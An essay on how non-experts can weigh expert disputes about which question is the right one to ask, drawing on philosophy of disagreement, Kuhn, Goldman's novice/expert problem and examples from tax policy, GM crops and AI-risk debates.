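# How outsiders should weigh experts who reject each other's questions

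## When experts disagree about the question itself

Experts can disagree about the answer to a question, or about whether it is the right question to ask. Suppose two economists forecast a new tax's first-year revenue, one at $40 billion and the other at $60 billion. The figure the treasury publishes at the end of the year will show which forecast was closer. Now suppose one economist judges the tax by its first-year revenue, and a colleague judges it by its effect on investment over twenty years. The treasury's accounts will not settle their dispute. The colleague calls the revenue figure useless as a guide to whether the tax is a good idea, and the revenue forecaster replies that the investment figure does not measure anything, because nobody can isolate what one tax does to investment over twenty years.

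Experts in an estimate dispute disagree about the answer to a question they all accept, while experts in a framing dispute disagree about which question, outcome, definition or kind of evidence is the right one. The difference matters to outsiders, meaning people such as policymakers, funders and jurors who must act on expert advice without the training to judge the dispute themselves. An outsider who hears forecasts of $40 billion and $60 billion can treat them as equally good, plan for around $50 billion, and probably do all right. In a framing dispute, where one expert may be talking about a year's revenue and another about two decades of investment, there is no midpoint to plan for. Experts in a framing dispute also tend to belong to camps, groups that share questions, methods and standards of evidence and whose members mostly cite and certify each other. Each expert can therefore usually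 find many qualified people who agree that the other side is asking the wrong question.

### The standard case of peer disagreement

Philosophers have studied disagreement closely only since about 2000, and they have mostly focused on estimate disputes. The standard case involves two epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally reliable on the question. In *The epistemic significance of disagreement*, Kelly (2006) requires peers to be equal in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the evidence and arguments on the question.

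The best-known example is a restaurant bill. Five friends agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the total evenly. One works out in his head that each person owes $43. Another, whose record at mental arithmetic is just as good, gets $45. In *Epistemology of disagreement*, first published in 2007, Christensen (2018) defends the conciliatory view that one should move towards the other person's answer. On this view, the first diner should become much less confident in $43 and treat the two sums as about equally likely.

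Bryan Frances and Jonathan Matheson, who survey the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, divide the strongest conciliatory position into three claims. First, learning that a peer disagrees gives one a reason to think one has made a mistake. Second, that reason is as strong as one's reason for thinking one got it right. Third, any grounds for discounting the peer must be independent of the disagreement. If two diners disagree about each person's share of a bill, a diner may discount the other's answer because "she has had a lot of wine", but not because "she says $45 and the answer is $43". On this view, if one peer gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3, both should move to 0.5. They average their confidence in a single claim, so neither diner has to believe that the share is $44, which both may know to be wrong.

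On the steadfast view, a person may keep a belief that a peer rejects. Peter van Inwagen defends this view by appealing to private evidence, an insight or experience that the person cannot share with the peer. Richard Feldman replied with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window, and one seems to see the dean on the lawn while the other sees nobody. Each has private evidence, but it still seems that both should become less confident. Kelly argues instead that when a competent peer has studied some evidence and come to believe a claim, the peer's belief is a sign that the evidence supports the claim. It is not further evidence for the claim itself, and treating it that way would count the same evidence twice.

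Both answers require a single proposition, which each party believes, disbelieves or assigns some probability, and a single body of evidence that both have seen, apart from private impressions. Weinberger and Bradley (2020), in *Making sense of non-factual disagreement in science*, argue that scientific disputes often don't meet these conditions, and that scientists sometimes cannot say what they are disagreeing about. One of their cases is econophysics, which applies models from physics to economies. Some econophysicists treat money as if it were energy passing between the molecules of a gas, and their models reproduce features of the real distribution of wealth. Mainstream economists dismiss these models because the total amount of money in them never changes, which leaves out growth and credit. Econophysicists know that real economies have both, but regard leaving them out as a fair simplification.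 The two groups may agree on every fact about wealth and still disagree about what an economic model may leave out. Weinberger and Bradley suggest there may be "no principled way" to split that difference.

The averaging rule could instead be applied to a bigger proposition, such as "first-year revenue is the right measure of this tax". Frances and Matheson make a similar move in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) entry, where they turn disputes about what to do into disputes about whether "we should do it" is true. But averaging this way does not help an outsider much. Someone who ends up 50 percent confident that revenue is the right measure still has no common figure for the tax, and no agreed evidence for revising that confidence, because the camps dispute what counts as evidence. The rule about independent grounds is also hard to apply, because each camp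 discounts the other mainly for using bad methods, and the methods are what they are arguing about. It may not even be clear that the two sides are peers, and Adam Elga has argued that opponents in broad moral and political disputes seldom regard each other that way. The steadfast answer is advice for the disputants and does not help an outsider, who has no position to hold.

### How an expert can refuse a question

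An expert can have a respectable reason to say "that is the wrong question", though the reply can sound evasive and sometimes is. Logicians have described one such reason fairly exactly. *Questions*, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry by Charles Cross and Floris Roelofsen, gives Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel's 1976 definition of a presupposition. A question presupposes a statement if and only if the statement must be true for the question to have a true answer.

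The question "Was there a quorum at the meeting?" has two direct answers, that there was a quorum and that there was not, and it presupposes that the meeting happened. Someone who knows that the meeting never took place cannot truthfully give either answer. She can instead give a corrective answer, one that denies the presupposition, such as "The meeting did not take place."

Suppose a clerk knows that a meeting never took place but insists on giving a probability that it had a quorum. If she says zero, readers will think the meeting was held with too few people. If she says 50 percent, she will seem unsure, though she isn't. A colleague who believes the meeting went ahead puts the chance of a quorum at 80 percent. The clerk averages that with her zero and reports 40 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the result mixes her colleague's opinion about attendance with her own knowledge that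 nobody met, because the form had no place to record that the meeting never happened.

Scientific questions can fail in the same way, though the fault is harder to see. Weinberger and Bradley borrow an example from Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines: will lowering cholesterol reduce the risk of heart disease? The question presupposes that a given reduction in total cholesterol has one effect. But there are two types of cholesterol, LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so the effect depends on which type falls and by how much. An expert who knows this can only reply "that depends on which kind you lower". Everyone can answer if the question is split into one about LDL and one about HDL, or if it says exactly how the treatment changes each. Epidemiologists have a harder version of this problem with obesity. They dispute whether it makes sense to estimate "the effect of obesity"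 without saying how a person would gain or lose the weight. Diet, surgery and illness can all make someone thinner, and there is no reason to expect them to have the same effect on health.

Experts often refuse a question because they find it unimportant, and outsiders should distinguish this from refusing a question because it rests on a false presupposition. The economist who cares about long-run investment accepts that the tax will raise a definite sum in its first year, but she denies that the sum should decide anything. She can still forecast it, and asking her again may well produce a usable number, but asking again will not help with an expert who thinks the quantity does not exist.

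### Rival lists of problems

The most influential explanation of why competent people in one field end up with different questions comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean, roughly, the package of theory, methods and standards that members of a scientific community learn together. A paradigm also includes a list of the problems a theory has to solve, and supporters of competing paradigms often disagree about that list.

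Kuhn's main example is gravity. Followers of Aristotle and Descartes expected a theory of motion to explain why pieces of matter attract each other. Newton's theory described the attraction with great precision but did not explain it, and many contemporaries rejected the theory for that reason. By the middle of the eighteenth century almost everyone had accepted that matter simply attracts matter, and physicists stopped asking why. Something similar happened in chemistry. Chemists before Lavoisier explained combustion by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. They also used phlogiston to explain why metals resemble one another, which Lavoisier's chemistry could not explain. For much of the nineteenth century chemists did not count this against a theory, because they no longer expected theories to explain the qualities of substances.

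When two camps disagree about which problems matter, an outsider can't judge between them by counting how many problems each has solved, because each camp does well on its own list and less well on its opponent's. Kuhn says that the resulting debates are partly circular and that the two sides inevitably talk past each other to some degree.

Some of the discarded questions were good ones, so an outsider cannot simply trust the winning camp's list. Einstein's general relativity explained gravitational attraction, and twentieth-century chemists went back to explaining the colours and other qualities of substances, with great success. So when a camp calls a question unscientific, that is good evidence that the camp's methods cannot answer it at present, but weaker evidence that the question has no answer.

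Kuhn thought evidence plays a part in these contests, though readers sometimes take him to have said otherwise. He denied that either side could prove its case, but he went on to list the arguments that do win people over. In the dispute over whether light is a wave, Siméon Poisson, an opponent, worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory implied a white spot at the centre of the shadow of a round disk, which seemed absurd. Fresnel showed that the spot is there, and French resistance collapsed. Although each camp had its own list of problems to solve, both could see the spot. Persuasion can be slow, however. Most of Lavoisier's contemporaries made up their minds within a decade, but Newton's theory took more than half a century to win general acceptance, and few people who need expert advice can wait that long.

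### Deep disagreement, and how common it is

The philosopher Robert Fogelin (2005), in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, first published in 1985, was more pessimistic about what argument can do. Fogelin argued that ordinary argument works because the parties share many unstated beliefs and preferences, along with procedures for settling disputes. Two baseball fans who disagree about who hit more triples last year can look it up, but if one of them rejected record books in general, the other would have no further argument to offer.

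A deep disagreement arises when the background principles themselves clash. Fogelin's fullest example is the dispute over affirmative action quotas. Opponents argue that quotas are unfair because they benefit some people who never suffered from prejudice and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters reply that the prejudice fell on people as members of a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The two sides can agree on all the history and statistics and still disagree, because one assumes that only individuals have moral claims and the other that groups have them too. Fogelin concluded that no rational procedure can resolve such a dispute, because the two sides lack the common ground needed to have an argument at all.

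Andrew Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replied that Fogelin's own examples count against his conclusion. People have argued about abortion and quotas for years, some of them at a very high level. They could do so because they share a large body of beliefs. Lugg also thinks Fogelin has the order backwards. People often reach common ground by arguing, as they expose weak points in each other's views and find they have to repair their own. Feldman (2005), in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, also rejects Fogelin's conclusion, and Almagro, in *Deep disagreement and deep conflict*, observes that scientists routinely bring different standards of evidence to the same discussion and still learn from each other. Fogelin himself had said that deep disagreements need not be common.

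Lugg's side seems to have the stronger case on disputes among scientific camps. Rival economists accept the same arithmetic and mostly the same national accounts. The causes of their quarrels can also be mundane. Weinberger and Bradley warn philosophers against tracing every such dispute to a clash of grand theories, because often the scientists have trained on different tools and distrust tools that do not help with the problems they know. They cite a dispute between molecular biologists and conventional plant breeders, who work in neighbouring fields and seemed to disagree about the safety of genetically modified crops. Much of their disagreement was about details of method, although institutions and values also played a part.

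But Lugg's reply is less reassuring to an outsider than to a philosopher. Lugg saw no way to resolve the quota dispute at the time, and argued only that reason might help resolve it later. A minister who has to set a tax rate this spring is in much the same position whether the economists' dispute is unresolvable in principle or will take another fifteen years to resolve.

### What each outsider controls

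The minister still has to act, even after suspending judgment. Frances and Matheson describe a doctor whose colleagues are evenly split between surgery and continued medication. She can reasonably have no opinion about which is better, but she cannot avoid treating the patient one way or the other, because every day she spends thinking is another day on medication. All outsiders are in the doctor's position, but they differ in how much say they have over the question.

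A policymaker can choose the question. If the government wants the tax to pay for hospitals next year, first-year revenue is the right measure for that purpose, and the minister can ask both camps to forecast it. The economist who cares about investment may think the purpose short-sighted, but she can still answer. This power is easy to misuse, since choosing the question may also mean choosing which camp's methods will count. A minister who adopts one camp's question without noticing that there was another takes a side in the dispute without realizing it.

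A funder, such as a research council or a charitable foundation, has less need to choose between camps. It can pay two camps to pursue different questions and see what each finds. Its budget and the number of deserving camps limit this approach, and it still needs some way to tell an unusual question from a worthless one.

The law gives a juror the question, for instance whether a chemical more likely than not caused this plaintiff's illness, and the court wants a verdict on it. One expert may testify that it did. Another may say that science can estimate rates of illness in large groups but cannot determine what caused one person's illness. The second expert has given a corrective answer, one that rejects the question, and might be right, but the juror cannot ask for a better question.

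## Working out what the camps disagree about

Before deciding whom to believe, an outsider should write down the question each camp asks, its answer, what the question presupposes, and why the camp rejects the other side's question. Each camp should then correct its own entries, because opponents often describe each other's views badly.

Genetically modified crops make a good example, because the experts divide partly by discipline. Molecular geneticists help design the plants, while ecologists study how plants affect their surroundings. The science policy researcher Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, points out that the claimed benefits are mostly effects the designers intended, such as higher yields. The claimed risks mostly come from interactions nobody planned, such as genes spreading into wild plants. A simplified record of the two positions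 might look like this:

| | Geneticists | Ecologists |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does this crop do what we designed it to do, and can people eat it safely? | What will this crop do to other species once farmers grow it widely? |
| Answer | Yes, and it needs less pesticide | It may pass genes to wild relatives and harm pollinating insects |
| Presupposition | The crop behaves much the same wherever it grows | The crop's effects can be separated from those of the farming around it |
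| Reason for rejecting the rival question | It is too open-ended for any test to settle | It leaves out the effects that nobody planned |

The two answers are compatible. A crop can be safe to eat, need less pesticide and still spread its genes to wild plants, so averaging the answers would make no sense.

### Sorting the points of conflict

Where the answers do conflict, the outsider breaks each argument into separate claims and looks for claims that one camp makes and the other denies. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, divide the claims people argue from into five kinds. Each kind needs a different remedy:

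- Current fact: have modified genes already reached native Mexican maize? Field samples can settle this, if both camps accept the test beforehand.
- Forecast: will insects become resistant to insecticidal crops within ten years? Time will tell, and the camps can meanwhile put dates and probabilities on their predictions.
- Cause: do modified crops raise small farmers' yields? Experiments and careful comparisons can narrow the dispute.
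- Definition: is a food "safe" if rats stay healthy on it for 90 days? The camps can agree on a wording, or split the question and answer each part.
- Value: how much risk to wild plants is cheaper food worth? No data will settle this. It takes bargaining, a vote, or someone with the authority to decide.

*The Methodology of Normative Policy Analysis* (Robert and Zeckhauser, 2011) gives a finer classification for policy disputes. It divides disputes about values into standing (who counts), criteria (what counts) and weights (how much each person or criterion counts). All three came up when the US Congress debated health insurance in 2009 and 2010. Legislators disagreed about whether benefits to illegal immigrants should count, whether the size of the public sector mattered in itself, and how to balance higher premiums for the young and healthy against wider coverage. Weights are probably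 the easiest to bargain over, because it is easier to compromise on the size of a premium increase than on whether a person counts.

They also divide disputes about how the world works into disputes over estimates, models and scope. Economists who argue about the minimum wage may share a model of the labour market but disagree about a number in it. Scope is the part of the world that an analysis covers, and it is easy to overlook. A climate policy analysis that covers only one country counts everything that country spends on cutting emissions but only that country's share of the benefit, so it tends to favour doing less than a global analysis would. Two analysts can therefore agree on the facts and reach opposite recommendations because their scopes differ. A difference in scope belongs in the first row of the record, as a difference in the question.

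Some conflicts depend on others, so finding the underlying ones saves time. Koçak and colleagues compared the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can control superintelligent AI permanently. Of the seven conflicts they found, four, including whether engineers can build in reliable obedience, followed from a disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. An outsider with limited time would do best to focus on that forecast.

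### The same method applied to a whole debate

Koçak and colleagues used language models to sort arguments about AI on a much larger scale. They covered almost all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast's long interviews feature many AI researchers and technology executives. Two models separately summarised what each guest said about the effects of AI and extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. A third model compared the two versions and produced a final one. This gave 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, each typically resting on four to seven premises.

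Speakers often left out premises their arguments needed, and the models filled them in. The models supplied about 43 percent of the value premises and 40 percent of the definitions, but only about 5 percent of the forecasts. An outsider filling in a record should therefore ask experts directly about their values and definitions.

The researchers then took three topics and paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. They used the models to check whether one person could hold both conclusions in a pair at once. If not, the models identified the claims that clashed, sorted them into the five kinds, and marked as "roots" those that did not depend on any other clash.

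| | Extinction risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that contradicted each other | 82.0% | 36.9% | 25.7% |
| Roots: current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Roots: forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Roots: causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Roots: definitions | 4.0% | 0.2% | 10.4% |
| Roots: values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 29.6% |

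For an outsider facing a framing dispute, I think the second row matters most.

Most of the optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about jobs and about relationships were compatible, so a tally of optimists against pessimists would have counted people as opponents when they did not contradict each other. The two sides mostly did contradict each other on extinction risk, usually over what AI will do and why.

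The jobs debate also shows that one dispute can need two remedies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about whether the gains will spread widely and whether the labour market will recover without help, and economists can study both questions. They also disagree about what society owes people who lose out from a change that benefits people on average, which economists cannot settle for them.

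These figures describe the guests of one podcast, whose host chose them, and cover only the reasons people gave in public. Most of the paired speakers were not answering each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some conflicts and exposed new ones. Machine classification adds error. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked only the extraction, not the later comparisons. At the comparison stage, both first-pass models found the conflict in only 69 to 74 percent of cases. The relationships debate was also small, and although it had more value and definition conflicts than its mix of premises would predict, the difference was not statistically significant. The broad finding about extinction risk has some independent support, since a months-long adversarial collaboration on AI also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and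 causes.

A more serious limit here is that the five kinds have no separate category for disputes about what counts as evidence. The investor Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments about human extinction from AI as untestable, while the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a specific way an AI could escape human control. The models classified their clash over testability as "current fact", although no survey of current facts would resolve it. For each point of conflict, an outsider should therefore note whether the camps dispute only the claim or also what would count as evidence for it.

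### Reasons for rejecting a question

The reasons a camp rejects its rival's question, listed in the last row of the record, need to be sorted separately. Five are common, and an outsider can test each one.

An expert may say that the question has a false presupposition. LeCun, for example, objects that people who fear an AI takeover wrongly assume superintelligence will arrive in a single event. An outsider can test such an objection by stating the presupposition as a separate claim and asking both camps for their evidence. If the presupposition is false, the outsider should drop or reword the question. If the camps disagree about it, the outsider should classify that disagreement along with the others. In LeCun's case, it is a disagreement about a forecast.

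Experts sometimes reject a question because its terms are undefined. Simon Knight and Kristine Deroover of the University of Technology Sydney examined articles by researchers on whether social media harms children and whether governments should ban children from it. Most of the disagreement was about what "use" and "harm" meant, and little was about who the experts were. Harm could mean loneliness or depression, but also political polarisation or offline violence. An outsider can test for this problem by asking a more precise question, such as whether an hour a day on video apps raises the rate of depression among 13-year-olds. If an expert still won't answer, they have some other objection.

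A camp may also say that no available method can answer the question. The outsider should then ask the camp that poses the question what it expects to see in the next few years that its opponents do not expect, and ask the objectors what data would satisfy them. Sometimes the only obstacle is that researchers cannot get existing data, such as data held by social media companies. Even when the objection is sound, it is a reason to have low confidence in any answer, not to act as if the answer were "no".

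Experts also commonly object that a question is about the wrong outcome. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded an AI companion app, reports that 80 percent of its conversations make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman prefers real human contact, though he does not dispute such measurements. An outsider can ask objectors what they would recommend if the rival measure came out as well as possible. If their recommendation stays the same, more data on that measure will not resolve the disagreement. If it changes, they do care about the outcome, and the dispute is about how much weight it deserves.

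Finally, a camp may say that asking the question does harm. Robert and Zeckhauser describe this objection to research on geoengineering, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Many people believe that even discussing it seriously will weaken efforts to cut emissions, by offering hope of a cheaper fix. A question can have a correct answer even if asking it does harm. The objection is a claim about cause and effect, so outsiders can test it by identifying who would behave differently because someone asked, and then looking for evidence that they do.

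Camps also accuse each other of incompetence and bias. *Why do scientists disagree?* lists both among the possible causes of scientific disputes, along with choices of method and the uncertainty of the world itself. These accusations are about the experts themselves, so an outsider can work out what the experts are saying before judging the accusations.

### Does talk of AI extinction distract from present harms?

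Critics of the debate about AI extinction often combine two of these objections, that the risk is speculative and that talking about it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. For example, *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that calls "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and wants discussion of "actual risks" instead.

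Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim about attention on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024, publishing their hypotheses and plans in advance. Of the 10,800 participants, 1,500 lived in Britain and the rest in the United States. Each participant read five news items on one topic, which was either AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later experiments, how likely those outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

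The extinction items raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first and third experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. The best evidence that they distract people from present harms came from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. Participants consistently thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

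This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that frightening headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias and misinformation, but we can infer little from it about funders and legislators. A survey participant can rate both risks highly, but a foundation that spends a million dollars on one cannot spend the same million on the other, and a committee has limited time for hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Researchers could look for these effects in grant records and legislative calendars, though it would be hard to tell how the money and time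 would otherwise have been used.

### Conflicts of values that look like gaps in evidence

The most common mistake in sorting disagreements is to treat a conflict of values as a lack of evidence, and then pay for research that cannot end the dispute. Advocates encourage this mistake. Robert and Zeckhauser observe that argument seldom changes people's values, so advocates often present a difference in values as a disagreement about models or data.

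Sarewitz argues that more research can make such disputes worse. Nature is complicated enough for honest scientists to collect sound facts to support several opposing positions, a condition he calls an "excess of objectivity". One of his examples is a proposed experiment to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean. Oceanographers wanted to run it, but biologists feared it would harm whales and other marine mammals. The US National Research Council reviewed the evidence and could neither confirm the danger nor rule it out. The oceanographers took its report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their opposition.

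Sarewitz also considers the Florida vote in the 2000 US presidential election, which should have been easy for experts to settle because the answer was a whole number. The official margin was 537 votes, and machines had rejected more than 175,000 ballots. A later newspaper recount found that either candidate could have won, depending on which marks counted as a valid vote, and statisticians could not have decided which marks should count by counting more carefully. The courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result without agreeing on the true count.

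He proposes a "quiet period" for scientific debate when an environmental dispute is stuck, during which the public would argue openly about values. Anyone who made a scientific claim in a public forum during that time would also have to state their values and interests. European surveys on genetically modified food suggest why this might help. In many countries, most people said they would not buy it even if it were safe, cheaper and better for the environment. More safety tests are unlikely to persuade them, although some may have said this because they doubted that anyone could know the food was safe.

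Lövbrand and Öberg (2005), in *Comment on "How science makes environmental controversies worse"*, agree that policymakers cannot simply get the answer from science. They object that a quiet period still assumes facts and values can be cleanly separated, which Sarewitz's own cases undermine. A dispute over temperature records, described in the Issues in Science and Technology essay *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics*, supports them. Two critics attacked a reconstruction of the past thousand years' temperatures, and two climate scientists defended it. The critics mainly wanted to avoid accepting a wrong reconstruction, which could lead to needless and expensive climate policies. The defenders also worried about rejecting a correct one, which could lead governments to ignore real warming. How much evidence is enough depends partly on which mistake seems worse, so the statistical judgments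 already involved values.

Lövbrand and Öberg are right about this, so some points in the record will belong under two headings. But an outsider can use Sarewitz's diagnosis without adopting his quiet period. The opposite error is to dismiss a dispute as a clash of values when evidence could help to settle parts of it. In the podcast debate on AI extinction, values made up only about a ninth of the root conflicts, and the others included forecasts and causal claims that evidence could help to settle. Before paying for another study, a funder can ask each camp which result would change its recommendation. If neither can name one, the study may still be worth doing, but it probably won't end the dispute.

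## Judging experts who do not recognise each other's expertise

An outsider who knows what the camps disagree about still has to judge each camp's claim that the other is incompetent or biased. The standard philosophical account of this problem is Goldman's *Experts* (2001), which asks how a novice, his word for an outsider, can justifiably trust one of two experts who contradict each other. Scientists judge colleagues partly by checking claims against their own knowledge, but a novice knows too little to do that. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, which argues that philosophers should drop the problem, agrees that novices have very poor prospects of settling the issue for themselves.

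Goldman compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each of two witnesses was there and how good their eyesight is. For judging experts, Goldman suggests five sources of evidence: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. The Australian Parliamentary Library's *When experts conflict* recommends that legislators use all of these except credentials, and use them in combination. That is good advice when two doctors disagree about a diagnosis, but in a framing dispute the sources tend to fail together, because most of them depend on each camp's own idea of good work.

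### Arguments

Outsiders usually cannot check an expert's technical premises or tell how strongly those premises support the conclusion, but they can watch how a debate goes. Goldman thinks that if one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first knows more. He puts much less weight on quick and fluent replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them without knowing much.

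Silence is harder to interpret when experts reject each other's questions. An ecologist who ignores a geneticist's figures on pesticide use may have no answer to them, or may think them irrelevant to the crop's effect on wild plants. Each camp would judge the exchange by different standards and could sincerely believe it had won. An outsider can still ask the ecologist whether the figures are wrong or correct but irrelevant, and needs no training to notice a refusal to say which. An outsider can also check whether each expert describes the opponent's published position accurately.

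### Counting heads

Anyone counting the experts on each side first has to decide who is an expert. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objects that a large survey of AI researchers left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics. Adding them might have changed the result, and the camps disagree about which conferences to include.

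The experts may also have copied each other. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and argues that their agreement adds nothing to the guru's word. For example, suppose an outsider thinks a drug is as likely to work as not. An expert says it works, and she would say so 80 percent of the time if it did and 20 percent of the time if it didn't. Her answer is four times as likely if the drug works, so the outsider's odds should rise to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 percent. A second, equally good expert who has run a separate trial and agrees multiplies the odds by four again, to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. But if the second expert would have repeated the first one's answer whether or not it was true, the odds stay at 4 to 1.

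A second expert who goes along with the first only 40 percent of the time still adds nothing if he is just as likely to do so when she is wrong as when she is right. His opinion adds something if he would sometimes have caught her mistake, for instance by looking hard for flaws in her reasoning. Goldman concludes that a small group of experts can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other.

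Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about dependent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it rests on an illegitimate assumption. An outsider can sometimes learn something from a follower's agreement. A follower who compared several gurus before choosing one has given some evidence that this guru is the best of them. Some young researchers choose a camp that way, though many probably just adopt the views of their doctoral supervisor.

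Most experts are neither clones nor strangers, so it helps to know how much a partly dependent group is worth. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that dependent sources carry as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n experts estimate the same quantity, their errors all have variance s², and the errors of any two experts have correlation r. The variance of their average is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of k independent experts would have variance s²/k. Setting the two equal gives

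k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Twenty experts with r = 0.5 are therefore worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent experts. Even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two, because k can never exceed 1/r, a limit that *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives.

| Number of experts | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
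| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

By this measure, five experts with r = 0.1 carry more information than a hundred with r = 0.3.

The formula assumes that all the experts answer the same question, that they are equally reliable, and that every pair is equally correlated. It also assumes that their errors average out to zero over many questions, so it ignores any consistent bias in one direction. In a framing dispute, the first assumption is false, and usually the third is too, since members of one camp tend to share more errors with each other than with their opponents. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) finds that when experts are correlated within groups but independent across them, the best estimate is a weighted average of the group averages. Hearing from a tenth member of a camp then mostly helps the outsider learn what that camp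 thinks.

It is also hard to measure r. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, could do so because they used AI models as judges on tasks with known answers. Their main group of ten judges consisted of five small, freely available models, each run with two different prompts. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared errors about as much as models from the same company. Human experts may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that people are independent because they have different employers.

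The effective number of independent judges does not measure how good the experts are. A majority vote of those three models was right 93.3 percent of the time. A mixed group of eleven that included weaker models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority was right only 91.5 percent of the time.

In a framing dispute nobody can measure r this way, because the camps do not agree on which answers are errors. The outsider also cannot infer r from how often experts agree, since experts who are all correct agree too. She can ask whether they trained together, used the same data, or relied on the same few papers, as each side in the debate over salt tends to do. Agreement between people who used different methods, and especially between members of rival camps, is much stronger evidence than the agreement of one more expert from the same camp. The Australian Parliamentary Library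 considers head counts most justifiable when the numbers are heavily on one side.

### Credentials, interests and track records

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Established experts certify a student who has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. When each camp certifies its own members, a doctorate mostly shows that one camp approves of its holder. An outsider who counts both the experts on each side and their doctorates is therefore counting much the same thing twice. American courts face a similar problem when they ask whether a method is generally accepted, because someone must first decide which field's acceptance matters.

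Credentials that both camps respect are still useful as evidence of skill, though they don't show whether the skill is relevant. Economists can accept that an econophysicist's physics degree shows real skill with models of gases and still dispute whether that skill helps anyone understand money.

Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But money can also influence which questions researchers ask. A seed company might fund only sound research, but all of it on pesticide savings and none on wild plants. A whole camp can also share a bias, for example if it has to exaggerate its evidence to win grants. Both camps usually have something to gain, so accusations of self-interest may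 not favour either side. The Parliamentary Library suggests treating an interest as a reason to examine a claim more closely. In a framing dispute, that should include asking which studies nobody had a reason to fund.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five sources of evidence. Most people today could only guess whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, someone who cannot repair an air conditioner can tell when it is working again. Once a few experts have proved themselves in this way, outsiders can give some trust to the people those experts have trained or recommended.

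In a framing dispute, each camp has a record on its own questions. A geneticist who has repeatedly produced higher-yielding crops has shown expertise in raising yields, but not in predicting where the crops' genes will spread. Trust that passes from teacher to student also tends not to extend beyond the camp. Some records do not exist yet, such as the results of a policy meant to raise investment over twenty years. The relevance of others is disputed. Some AI researchers, for example, question whether success at short-term forecasting carries over to long-term risks. The most useful successes are those that both camps would have accepted as a test beforehand, such as the bright spot that Fresnel's theory of light implied would appear at the centre of a disc's shadow. An outsider can ask each expert for a list of past predictions, and then ask the other camp what is missing from it.

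### When opponents need not count each other as peers

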